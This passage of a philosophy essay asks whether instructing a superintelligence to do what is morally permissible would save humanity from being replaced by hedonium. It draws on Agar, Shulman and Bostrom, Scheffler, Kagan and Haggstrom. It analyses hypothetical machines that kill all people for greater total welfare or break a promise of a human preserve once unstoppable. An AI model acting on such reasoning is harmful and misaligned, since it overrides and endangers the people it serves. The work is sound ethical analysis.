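The most direct way to avoid step two is to refuse step one. Agar (2012) defends a refusal of this kind in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. His argument is about post-persons, who would be super-patients rather than super-beneficiaries because their moral status would be higher than ours.

Many philosophers think that nothing could rank above a person. On their view, anyone capable of practical reasoning has crossed a threshold, and reasoning better makes no further difference. Agar replies that a threshold can be weak, so that small improvements make no difference but large ones might. A language school can put students of somewhat different abilities in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Similarly, persons might be equal to one another but rank below some much more capable being. Agar also takes up McMahan's suggestion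 that inviolability comes in degrees, so that saving enough lives to justify sacrificing an innocent person might not justify sacrificing a post-person.

If post-persons existed, their needs would take precedence over ours. Agar therefore regards them as "especially morally needy beings" whom we have no duty to create. We can avoid having to meet their needs by not creating them. The same reasoning applies to efficient minds with ordinary moral status. Similarly, a couple may choose not to have a third child because the two they have would get less attention, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the third child.

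*Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that Agar's argument favors mere persons. The charge seems weak at step one, when there are no post-persons to treat unfairly. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects more specifically to Agar's inference that we would lose out as rhesus monkeys have lost out because humans exist. Humans often mistreat monkeys, but Agar assumes that post-persons would always act rightly. If morality requires them to compensate us for whatever they take, we might be no worse off. This could also protect the humans at step two, but only if what the machine owes them isn't determined solely by adding up well-being.

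Even if we did lose out, Douglas thinks the value of the new lives might outweigh our loss. He imagines a world with all the existing animals except persons, and a godlike observer who can add persons to it. Adding them would make life worse for the other animals, but it isn't clear that it would be wrong. A hard narrow view that includes animals implies that it would be wrong and, by the same standard, that nobody should have created us. This is uncomfortable for defenders of humanity, though those who accept it can say that the other animals would have been right to object to our creation.

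Some views don't permit refusal. Shulman and Bostrom mention theories on which we have no reason to fill the future with happiness but must make sure that its total well-being is not negative. If some future lives will be miserable, such a theory may require us to create super-beneficiaries to offset them. In practice, refusal also works only if everyone takes part. If a single developer creates the minds anyway, all of humanity faces step two.

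### A guaranteed share

Existing people might instead have a right to the reserve. Many moral theories treat giving away your own possessions as generous rather than required, and forbid taking other people's possessions just because someone else would gain more from them. Such a right blocks step two as a constraint against killing blocks Convert.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three divisions of resources: everything for humans, everything for super-beneficiaries, and 99.99 percent for super-beneficiaries with 0.01 percent for humans. On the total view, the third division is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They guess that humans might find it at least 90 percent as desirable as having everything themselves, because advanced technology would make even a small share enormous. Agreeing to this division in advance is attractive, but a problem arises afterwards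 because the humans' 0.01 percent would also do more good if it went to the super-beneficiaries.

In the two-step example, the digital minds would make up more than 99 percent of the population, so in a democracy they could vote to take the reserve. Humans would need a justification that the minds could accept, and being made of flesh is unlikely to be one. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether human privilege would resemble racial supremacy, and they suggest testing any arrangement against two principles. Under these principles, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence.

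A rule about reproduction does better on this test. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would limit births, perhaps by requiring would-be parents to post a bond. If people could duplicate themselves, the original might have to share one vote with all the copies. Such rules could apply to both humans and digital minds. Anyone who created somebody would have to provide for them without drawing on anyone else's share, as the machine does when it runs the minds on spare energy. The rule is easier to defend while the minds are doing well at 50 each. It would be harder to defend if they were starving because their creator had planned badly and the humans refused to help.

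The paper also considers creating a large majority of happy minds who want humans to keep their share. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, these minds might gain nothing by taking the reserve, so even someone who judges outcomes by total well-being could leave it with the humans. If well-being is pleasure, the minds would still gain by taking it. It may also be objectionable to engineer somebody's preferences to secure their consent. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking what we would think of shaping human children the same way, and most of us would be uneasy about parents who designed a child to be content with less than its siblings.

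### Equality and priority

A third answer is to change the rule for dividing the reserve, so that the reserve doesn't simply go to whoever gains the most. The effect on humans depends on what the new rule equalizes.

Dividing resources equally would be disastrous for humans. If digital minds that multiply quickly have the same claim to a basic income as humans, equal payments will fall toward what a digital mind needs to survive, which is too little for a human. With Bostrom's numbers, if 10^45 beings share a galaxy of a hundred billion stars like the sun, each gets about a fifth of a gram of matter, less than 1/300,000 of the weight of a human body.

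Equalizing well-being has the opposite effect, because humans need much more of the reserve than the minds do to be equally well off. Suppose the machine can divide the reserve in any proportion, and that benefits rise in proportion to the share. If humans get 95 percent of the reserve, humans and minds are equally well off, at about 96 each. The total is less than a tenth of what it would be if the minds got everything.

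Giving priority to the worse off leads to an intermediate result. As before, an extra unit of well-being for someone at level *x* has weight 1/*x*^*p*.

| *p* | Share of the reserve for humans | Each human | Each mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 6% | 25 | 988 |
| 3 | 42% | 54 | 626 |
| 5 | 71% | 77 | 336 |
| Full equality | 95% | 96 | 96 |

Humans start to receive something once *p* reaches a little under 2. This result is more encouraging than most, but it depends on there being only a trillion minds. With 10^45 minds at the same levels of well-being, *p* would have to exceed 21.

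The case for favoring existing humans also depends on humans being the ones who are worse off. Companies replace old versions of software quickly, and Shulman and Bostrom worry that they might do the same to digital minds. Such minds could be mature and capable of living for a very long time, yet be deleted after a few hours. If dying young is a serious deprivation, these minds would have some of the strongest claims, and a rule that favors the worst off would put them ahead of humans who have already lived for decades.

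### Insects, which exist already

Huge numbers of nonhuman beings with competing interests may already exist. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review three recent books on the moral claims of animals and AI and ask whether the books' principles would radically lower humanity's priority.

Suppose that a being matters in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. The world's approximately 10^19 insects would then together matter as much as 10^13 humans, which is over a thousand times the human population. A similar argument about AI doesn't require adding anything up. If beings who can deliberate as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and AI systems will soon deliberate that well, then humans will have to share the world with a possibly much larger population of equals.

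In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch argues for proportionate precautions toward any being that might realistically be sentient, and wants citizens' panels to decide what is proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that if seats on a panel reflected each species' numbers, likely sentience and degree of sentience, insects might have about a hundred representatives for every human one. In an article that predates his book *The Moral Circle*, Jeff Sebo accepts that if ants would have more pleasure in total than humans, we should in principle bring about the ants, all else being equal. But he thinks humans have practical reasons to put themselves first for now. Webb Keane's anthropological book *Animals, Robots, Gods* describes how people might come to treat AI systems as servants, companions or gods. People who worshipped AI systems might also put the systems' interests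 above their own.

The review finds that all three authors stop short of the radical conclusions their arguments seem to support. It takes no position on whether readers should accept the principles and conclude that humans deserve much lower priority, or treat that conclusion as absurd and reject the principles.

Narrow views don't avoid this choice. Insects exist whatever we decide, so a view that adds up the well-being of all existing beings faces the problem of step two even if no one has taken step one. Defenders could say that only persons count, or that persons count far more. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to place an important threshold just below humans while denying that there could be another above us. Agar's post-persons would be above that second threshold.

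### Whether hedonium is anyone

All these claims assume that the new minds are individuals who persist long enough to gain something, which might not be true of hedonium. A machine that only maximizes pleasure has no reason to give its creations memories, plans or a sense of self unless these produce more pleasure than other uses of the same matter. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether the most efficient minds would be tiny or gigantic, and they note that some theories of consciousness seem to allow extremely simple systems to be conscious. The most efficient hedonium might be a mass of brief, unconnected experiences.

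It would then be unclear how many beings there were. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, faces a similar difficulty with more ordinary AI systems, which people can clone, fork or move between machines. One model on one cluster of chips might be a virtual friend to a hundred people. He mostly counts systems by the roles they play for their users, but hedonium has no users. A stream of pleasure that lasts a trillion years could belong to one very happy being, or to 3 × 10^19 beings who each last a second.

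If each being lasts only a second, the two-step problem disappears. None of those alive now could benefit from the Milky Way, because they would be gone before the machine could use it. Its matter would go to later beings, who are still merely possible. A presentist could therefore keep siding with the humans, however much hedonium there was. A single pulse of pleasure has no future to lose, and prolonging it might just add another pulse. The minds that companies delete after a few hours are different, because they could have gone on living and would have benefited from doing so.

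It is harder to make sense of the earlier suggestion that hedonium's pleasure might belong to nobody. Caviola and Saad mention the related idea that welfare might require both things that are good to have and a subject who has them.

None of this makes a difference on the total view combined with hedonism, because the total is the same however the pleasure is divided among subjects. Some defenders of the total view might insist that pleasure counts only as part of somebody's well-being. But a machine acting on that principle could add just enough memory to each stream of hedonium to make it a subject, which could then have a claim to the Milky Way.

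## Which views support choosing permissibility over rightness

A machine with the permissibility target uses people's wishes only to choose among morally permissible options. Those wishes can save existing people only if sparing them is permissible, and they make a difference only if a machine with the rightness target might have killed everyone.

### Required, forbidden or optional

Under hedonistic consequentialism as Bostrom defines it, Preserve is impermissible because it falls short of the best outcome by 10^45 happy lives, so both targets lead to Convert. The same is true of any theory that permits only the best outcome and ranks Convert first. Haggstrom adds a variant in which every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and evolution has deluded us about how happy we are. The best possible balance of enjoyment over suffering would then be zero, in a universe without sentient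 beings, so a machine with either target would kill everyone and create nobody.

Taken literally, Bostrom's wording might save everybody, but this loophole is unreliable. The machine must shut down if people acted impermissibly in building it with this goal. If only the best action is ever permissible, the builders almost certainly acted impermissibly, since they could have worked a little faster or more carefully. However, the instruction also requires the machine to follow its intended meaning, and Bostrom expects that people would probably die.

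If morality forbids Convert, both targets spare the people alive now, but choosing permissibility may still affect what happens to the rest of the universe. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, points out that a theory with constraints might still require us to do as much good as we can by permissible means. Under such a theory, the machine may not kill, but it has to choose Preserve over Keep regardless of what people want. It might even have to take over the galaxy after a last, childless generation. If morality requires only that the machine respect a few constraints, the permissibility target leaves much more room for people's wishes and could give them Keep.

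The hedge can save lives only if Convert is optional. That could be because Convert is best but the machine doesn't have to do what is best, or because no option is best. On the greedy kind of neutrality that Broome described, Convert and Preserve are each no worse than the other, so even a theory that forbids choosing a worse outcome when a better one is available permits both. The rightness target then gives no guidance, and the machine might as well choose at random, whereas the permissibility target settles the choice in people's favor. This way of justifying the hedge doesn't need any permission to do less than the best, but Broome thought this kind of neutrality absurd.

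The table assumes that people on reflection want to stay alive, that they lose nothing important by giving up the other galaxies, and that a machine with the rightness target takes the permissible option that is morally best, though not required.

| View | Convert | Preserve | Keep | Rightness target | Permissibility target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, only the best outcome permissible | required | forbidden | forbidden | Convert | Convert |
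| Most wide views | required | forbidden | forbidden | Convert | Convert |
| Mixed view, small fixed weight for new lives | required | forbidden | forbidden | Convert | Convert |
| Mixed view, low ceiling on the value of new lives | forbidden | required | forbidden | Preserve | Preserve |
| Hard narrow view | forbidden | allowed | allowed | Preserve or Keep | Preserve or Keep, as people wish |
| Soft narrow view, greedy neutrality | allowed | allowed | allowed | unsettled | whatever people want |
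| Constraint against killing, otherwise the best outcome required | forbidden | required | forbidden | Preserve | Preserve |
| Constraint against killing, nothing else required | forbidden | best | allowed | Preserve | Preserve or Keep, as people wish |
| Prerogative never to have to die for others | best | allowed | forbidden | Convert | Preserve, if the machine can act on people's prerogative |
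| Satisficing | best | allowed | allowed if good enough | Convert | Preserve or Keep, as people wish |

A constraint with a threshold can also make Convert optional, if killing is permissible but not required above the threshold. Otherwise, anyone who ranks Convert first and still wants the hedge to work needs a prerogative or a satisficing theory.

### Extra weight for one's own life

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes what he calls an agent-centred prerogative. Consequentialism tells people to care about their own lives and projects only as much as an impartial observer would. He objects that this threatens their integrity, by which he means that their actions should fit their values. He suggests letting each person count their own interests up to *M* times as much as other people's. You may then choose an option that isn't the best, as long as

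loss to others ≤ *M* × loss to you from doing what is best instead.

If *M* is 1,000, you may refuse to give up your life to save 900 strangers, but you must give it up to save 2,000. You may also give it up for the 900, because this theory always permits doing what is best. The hedge requires this combination, in which everyone may do what is best but does not always have to.

Scheffler considers a cruder prerogative that would require people to do what is best half the time and let them do anything they liked the other half. He rejects it because it would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and would place no moral limits on the egoist. Bostrom's preserve divides space in roughly the way this proposal divides time. If humans could do anything in their galaxy, including torture, the same complaint would apply. The permissibility target allows less than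 that, since it still rules out whatever is impermissible for the machine.

With Haggstrom's illustrative figure for the hedonium, a modest *M* makes no difference. If we treat the 8 billion existing people as one agent and count each death as a loss of 1, refusing to make way for 10^45 happy beings is permissible only if

*M* ≥ 10^45 / (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.25 × 10^35.

If each person stands to lose a billion billion times as much, *M* still has to be more than 10^17. It would be more natural to say that morality can never require certain sacrifices, however much others stand to gain. Scheffler raises this possibility in a note but doesn't decide whether it is true. He says that almost anyone who is neither an egoist nor a consequentialist has to face the question.

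The wording of the formula also matters. In the original text, Scheffler compares a person's sacrifice with how much worse the outcome would be. In a later essay he added to the book, he compares it with the "total net loss to others". This makes little difference when the same people exist either way, but hedonium beings who never exist don't lose anything. On the original wording, Preserve is worse by 10^45 happy lives, so *M* has to be enormous. On the later wording, the loss to others is zero, so any *M* is large enough.

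He doesn't discuss this, and probably had only existing people in mind. Still, the later wording is an interesting compromise because it lets us say that a universe of hedonium would be better while denying that anyone has to give up anything to bring it about. Its drawback, which hard narrow views share, is that nobody would have to accept even a scratched finger so that future generations could exist. The protection also ends once the better-off beings are alive, because they can then lose something too.

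### A machine with no life of its own

A prerogative belongs to whoever is acting, and Bostrom's instruction requires an action to be permissible for the AI. If the AI loses nothing by choosing Convert, it has no loss of its own to multiply by *M*, so it must do what is best. It could accept that each of us would be free to refuse to die for the sake of hedonium, and kill us anyway. This is compatible with Scheffler's theory, which has no general constraint against harming people, so our freedom to refuse doesn't imply that anyone has to respect the refusal.

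One reply is that the machine does have something at stake, since looking after people is its main project. The prerogative covers commitments and personal relationships as well as survival. Scheffler says that theories like his would often let people keep promises, or put those close to them first, even when the outcome isn't the best one. Perhaps the machine could protect humanity as a parent protects a child. But a machine devoted to making paperclips could then claim a prerogative to make paperclips. Scheffler wants to exclude projects like the torturer's, but Kagan argues that Scheffler's prerogative doesn't restrict the kind of project at all. The reply is also circular. The permissibility target commits the machine to serving people only within what is permissible, so that commitment can hardly be what makes it permissible to save them.

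A more promising reply is that representatives can use the permissions of the people they represent. Suppose a trustee manages an orphan's inheritance. Malaria nets would do more good than the orphan's education, but the trustee may pay for the education, as the orphan could if she were older. Likewise, the machine might decline on our behalf a sacrifice that we could have declined ourselves. This seems plausible for our lives and the resources we live on. It works less well for the rest of the Milky Way, which doesn't already belong to us as the inheritance belongs to the orphan.

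Under a constraint, which goes further, nobody may sacrifice a person who refuses. Convert is then forbidden, and the hedge is no longer needed to save lives. Neither the constraint nor the prerogative follows from the other. As Kagan notes, it can be wrong to impose a sacrifice on someone who is morally required to make it. Maybe you ought to donate a kidney to your brother, but a surgeon still may not take it by force. So the hedge saves lives only if the machine is allowed to kill us and also allowed to spare us, even though sparing us does nothing for the machine. That view is much more specific than the common thought that people can't be morally required to give up their lives.

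The people who write the instructions do have lives to lose. If nobody is ever morally required to die for others, they are permitted to build a machine that carries out Preserve, which saves everybody else as well as themselves. But this justifies only writing the preserve into the instructions or telling the machine to follow humanity's extrapolated volition, not telling it to do what is permissible for a machine.

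Bostrom also suggests instructing the machine to do whatever we would have had most reason to ask it to do. This fits the prerogative better, because our own survival gives us a reason even if it gives the machine none. He warns, however, that if people always have most reason to do what is morally best, as some philosophers think, this instruction amounts to the rightness target.

### Permission to kill a rich uncle

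Even if the machine could act on people's prerogative, the prerogative might allow too much. Kagan objects that Scheffler's formula depends on how much others lose, not on whether the agent causes the loss. Most of us think you don't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if *M* is high enough to let you keep the money, it also seems to let you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

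This gets far worse at the *M* needed to stop Convert, 1.25 × 10^35, which would let you kill everyone else on Earth to extend your own life by one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). A machine serving humanity as a whole under such a prerogative could permissibly wipe out an inhabited planet for the sake of scenery. An absolute right to refuse death is less extreme, since it applies only when your life is at stake. But without a constraint against harming, it would still let you kill any number of people to survive.

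Scheffler replies that the two ways of ending up with $10,000 affect you differently. Giving up money you already have usually hurts more than doing without money you never had. Killing your uncle may also bring fear, shame, social ostracism and prison, so you would seldom gain much by it. He grants that a psychopath might escape some of these effects, but adds that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be catastrophic, while a world in which they don't spend large sums on saving strangers is only far from ideal. This might support a rule against killing for gain. Both points are weaker for a superintelligence, which might feel no shame and have no police to fear. If it acts only once, there is also no general practice to worry about.

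He also offers a no-harm version of the prerogative, which lets people put their own interests first only if they don't harm others in pursuit of an outcome that isn't the best. One argument for it is that people find a ban on harming easier to learn and obey than a requirement to prevent harm. This version protects the uncle and the inhabited planet, but it still permits harm that leads to the best outcome, as Convert does.

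The no-harm version of the prerogative has odd implications. In an example from Scheffler, Edward may follow his favorite plan, which harms nobody but has the worst results, or make an extraordinary sacrifice to get the best results. He may not choose a plan with intermediate results if it requires him to harm someone. Similarly, suppose the machine can leave the Milky Way alone, kill half of humanity to convert half the galaxy, or kill everybody to convert all of it. If it can act on people's prerogative, the no-harm version lets it spare everyone or kill everyone, but not kill half.

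Kagan also doubts that anyone has properly justified a prerogative. David Heyd says we can't compare reasons to promote general welfare with reasons to pursue our own ends. That explains why people may decide either way about a large sacrifice, but it also implies that they never have to help anybody, even when the sacrifice would be tiny. Thomas Nagel compares the two kinds of reason and says a person's own reasons take priority when they are strong enough. But if they take priority, it is unclear why the person may still make the sacrifice.

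Scheffler's justification is that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal value, and that morality can reasonably reflect this. Kagan asks why people's partiality should limit what morality requires. He suggests two better arguments someone might develop: people may lack the motivation that a genuine requirement to do the best would need, or such a requirement might destroy valuable commitments and close relationships. The argument from motivation hardly applies to a machine, since its designers could give it whatever motivation the requirement needs. The argument from relationships might support some loyalty toward people, if a machine can have relationships of the relevant kind. Kagan concludes that the intuition that consequentialism demands too much may be mistaken. If it is, and Convert is the best outcome, choosing permissibility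 as the target does not protect anyone.

### Outcomes that are good enough

Satisficing theories make an action permissible if its outcome is good enough, even when a better one is available. They suit a machine better than a prerogative does because they don't require the agent to have anything at stake. Preserve achieves 99.999999999 percent of the happiness in Convert, enough to meet almost any standard. A machine that aims for rightness would still choose Convert because it is better, while one that aims for permissibility would let people keep their galaxy.

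A standard loose enough to make room for people also makes room for almost anything else. If 99.99 percent of the maximum is good enough, the machine may also fill the Milky Way with 10^45 minds whose misery is as intense as the hedonium's joy. That lowers the total by only twice as much as leaving the galaxy empty, or about two parts in a hundred billion. The machine may also kill all 8 billion people for no reason, since their deaths barely change the total. Under the permissibility target, it would do these things only if people wanted them, but the sorting step should have ruled them out before anyone's wishes were considered. Adding a constraint against harming people would fix this, but a firm constraint would also forbid Convert, and then existing people wouldn't need the hedge to stay alive.

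Satisficing also gives the wrong reason for sparing people. Suppose the machine could fill a spare galaxy with happy beings without making anyone worse off. Under a satisficing theory, it doesn't have to, as long as the universe is already good enough. Most people who like Bostrom's preserve wouldn't defend it on those grounds. They think the machine may do less than the best because doing the best would kill people, and that reasoning supports a prerogative instead.

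### Preferring the preserve when morality forbids it

Someone who accepts that morality requires Convert might choose Preserve anyway, as Bostrom is inclined to do. He maintains that such a person can still place great weight on morality.

Haggstrom denies that Bostrom's preference for Preserve is compatible with giving morality great weight. He imagines Bostrom doing the last bit of programming and deciding between the two worlds. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the decision affects only the Milky Way. Choosing Preserve would then be many orders of magnitude worse than any other wrong that people have committed on Earth. Saying that the loss is small as a fraction of the universe seems to him like excusing a murder because more than 7 billion people are still alive. One murder today removes about one part in 8 billion of the population, which is twelve times the fraction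 of hedonium that Preserve gives up. Haggstrom admits that he shares Bostrom's preference and might even be swayed by the argument from fractions.

Haggstrom's objection depends on there being just two options. If Keep is also available, the fate of the other galaxies is still open, and choosing Preserve over Keep may create 10^56 happy beings. If someone with $100 billion gave away all but one dollar, we would normally say that they cared a great deal about doing good, even if they should have given the last dollar too. But one dollar does very little, whereas the Milky Way could have supported 10^45 happy lives. The donor's generosity shows that they care about morality, but Haggstrom seems right that it doesn't make holding back that much any less wrong.

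The best reply would be that moral value really does depend on the share of possible good that we achieve. This has some appeal, since it is hard to care about the difference between 10^56 happy lives and slightly more. But judging by shares has several problems:

- **The order of decisions matters.** If the machine decides about all the galaxies at once, Preserve achieves nearly everything. If it converts the other galaxies first and then decides about the Milky Way, the same choice achieves nothing of what is still possible.
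- **Small exceptions add up.** If one part in a hundred billion is negligible, each living person could ask for a galaxy on that ground. Together they would take 8 percent of the universe.
- **Some outcomes have no shares.** In Haggstrom's variant where all sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure, the best total is zero, so no outcome achieves a share of it. A preserve would then be the only source of suffering in the universe, however small it was compared with the whole.

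We could instead return to the idea of a ceiling on the value of happy lives. This avoids the problem about order, because converting the Milky Way adds very little value even if the machine decides about it last. But if existing people's losses still count in full, Preserve becomes the morally best option, so aiming at rightness and aiming at permissibility both lead to it. Bostrom also can't use this reply within his own example, because hedonistic consequentialism counts every bit of pleasure equally.

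He could still say that the ceiling is on how much people care about morality, not on moral value itself. Someone might be willing to give up a hundred billion galaxies to do what is right, but not the last one as well. Many decent people probably have such limits, which explains how the preference for Preserve could be sincere and fairly stable. But he would have to concede that the act would still be a very serious wrong if hedonistic consequentialism were true.

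A commenter under KatjaGrace's post finds the objection "profoundly uncaring", arguing that if humanity had filled almost the whole universe with happiness, it would be harsh to call people monsters for wanting one galaxy. The commenter adds that if the universe is infinite and contains infinite value, a finite loss doesn't change the total. Another commenter replies that no finite action would then matter, so the argument would excuse far too much.

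The first commenter also argues, more practically, that people may be more likely to build a good superintelligence if they get to keep something. Bostrom similarly suggests that if the morally best proposal has no chance because it is too demanding, it may be morally better to promote one that is nearly as good and more likely to succeed. This reasoning holds even on the total view. If promising a preserve raises the chance of getting any hedonium from 50 percent to 50.0000001 percent, the expected gain is about two hundred times the loss from leaving the Milky Way to humans.

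This gives even a strict consequentialist a reason not to build a machine with the rightness target. But it doesn't support the permissibility target, because once the machine is running and nobody can stop it, breaking the promise would probably lead to the best outcome and so be the only permissible option. People can rely on the promise of a preserve only if the machine's instructions require it to leave the Milky Way alone, even when doing so is wrong.
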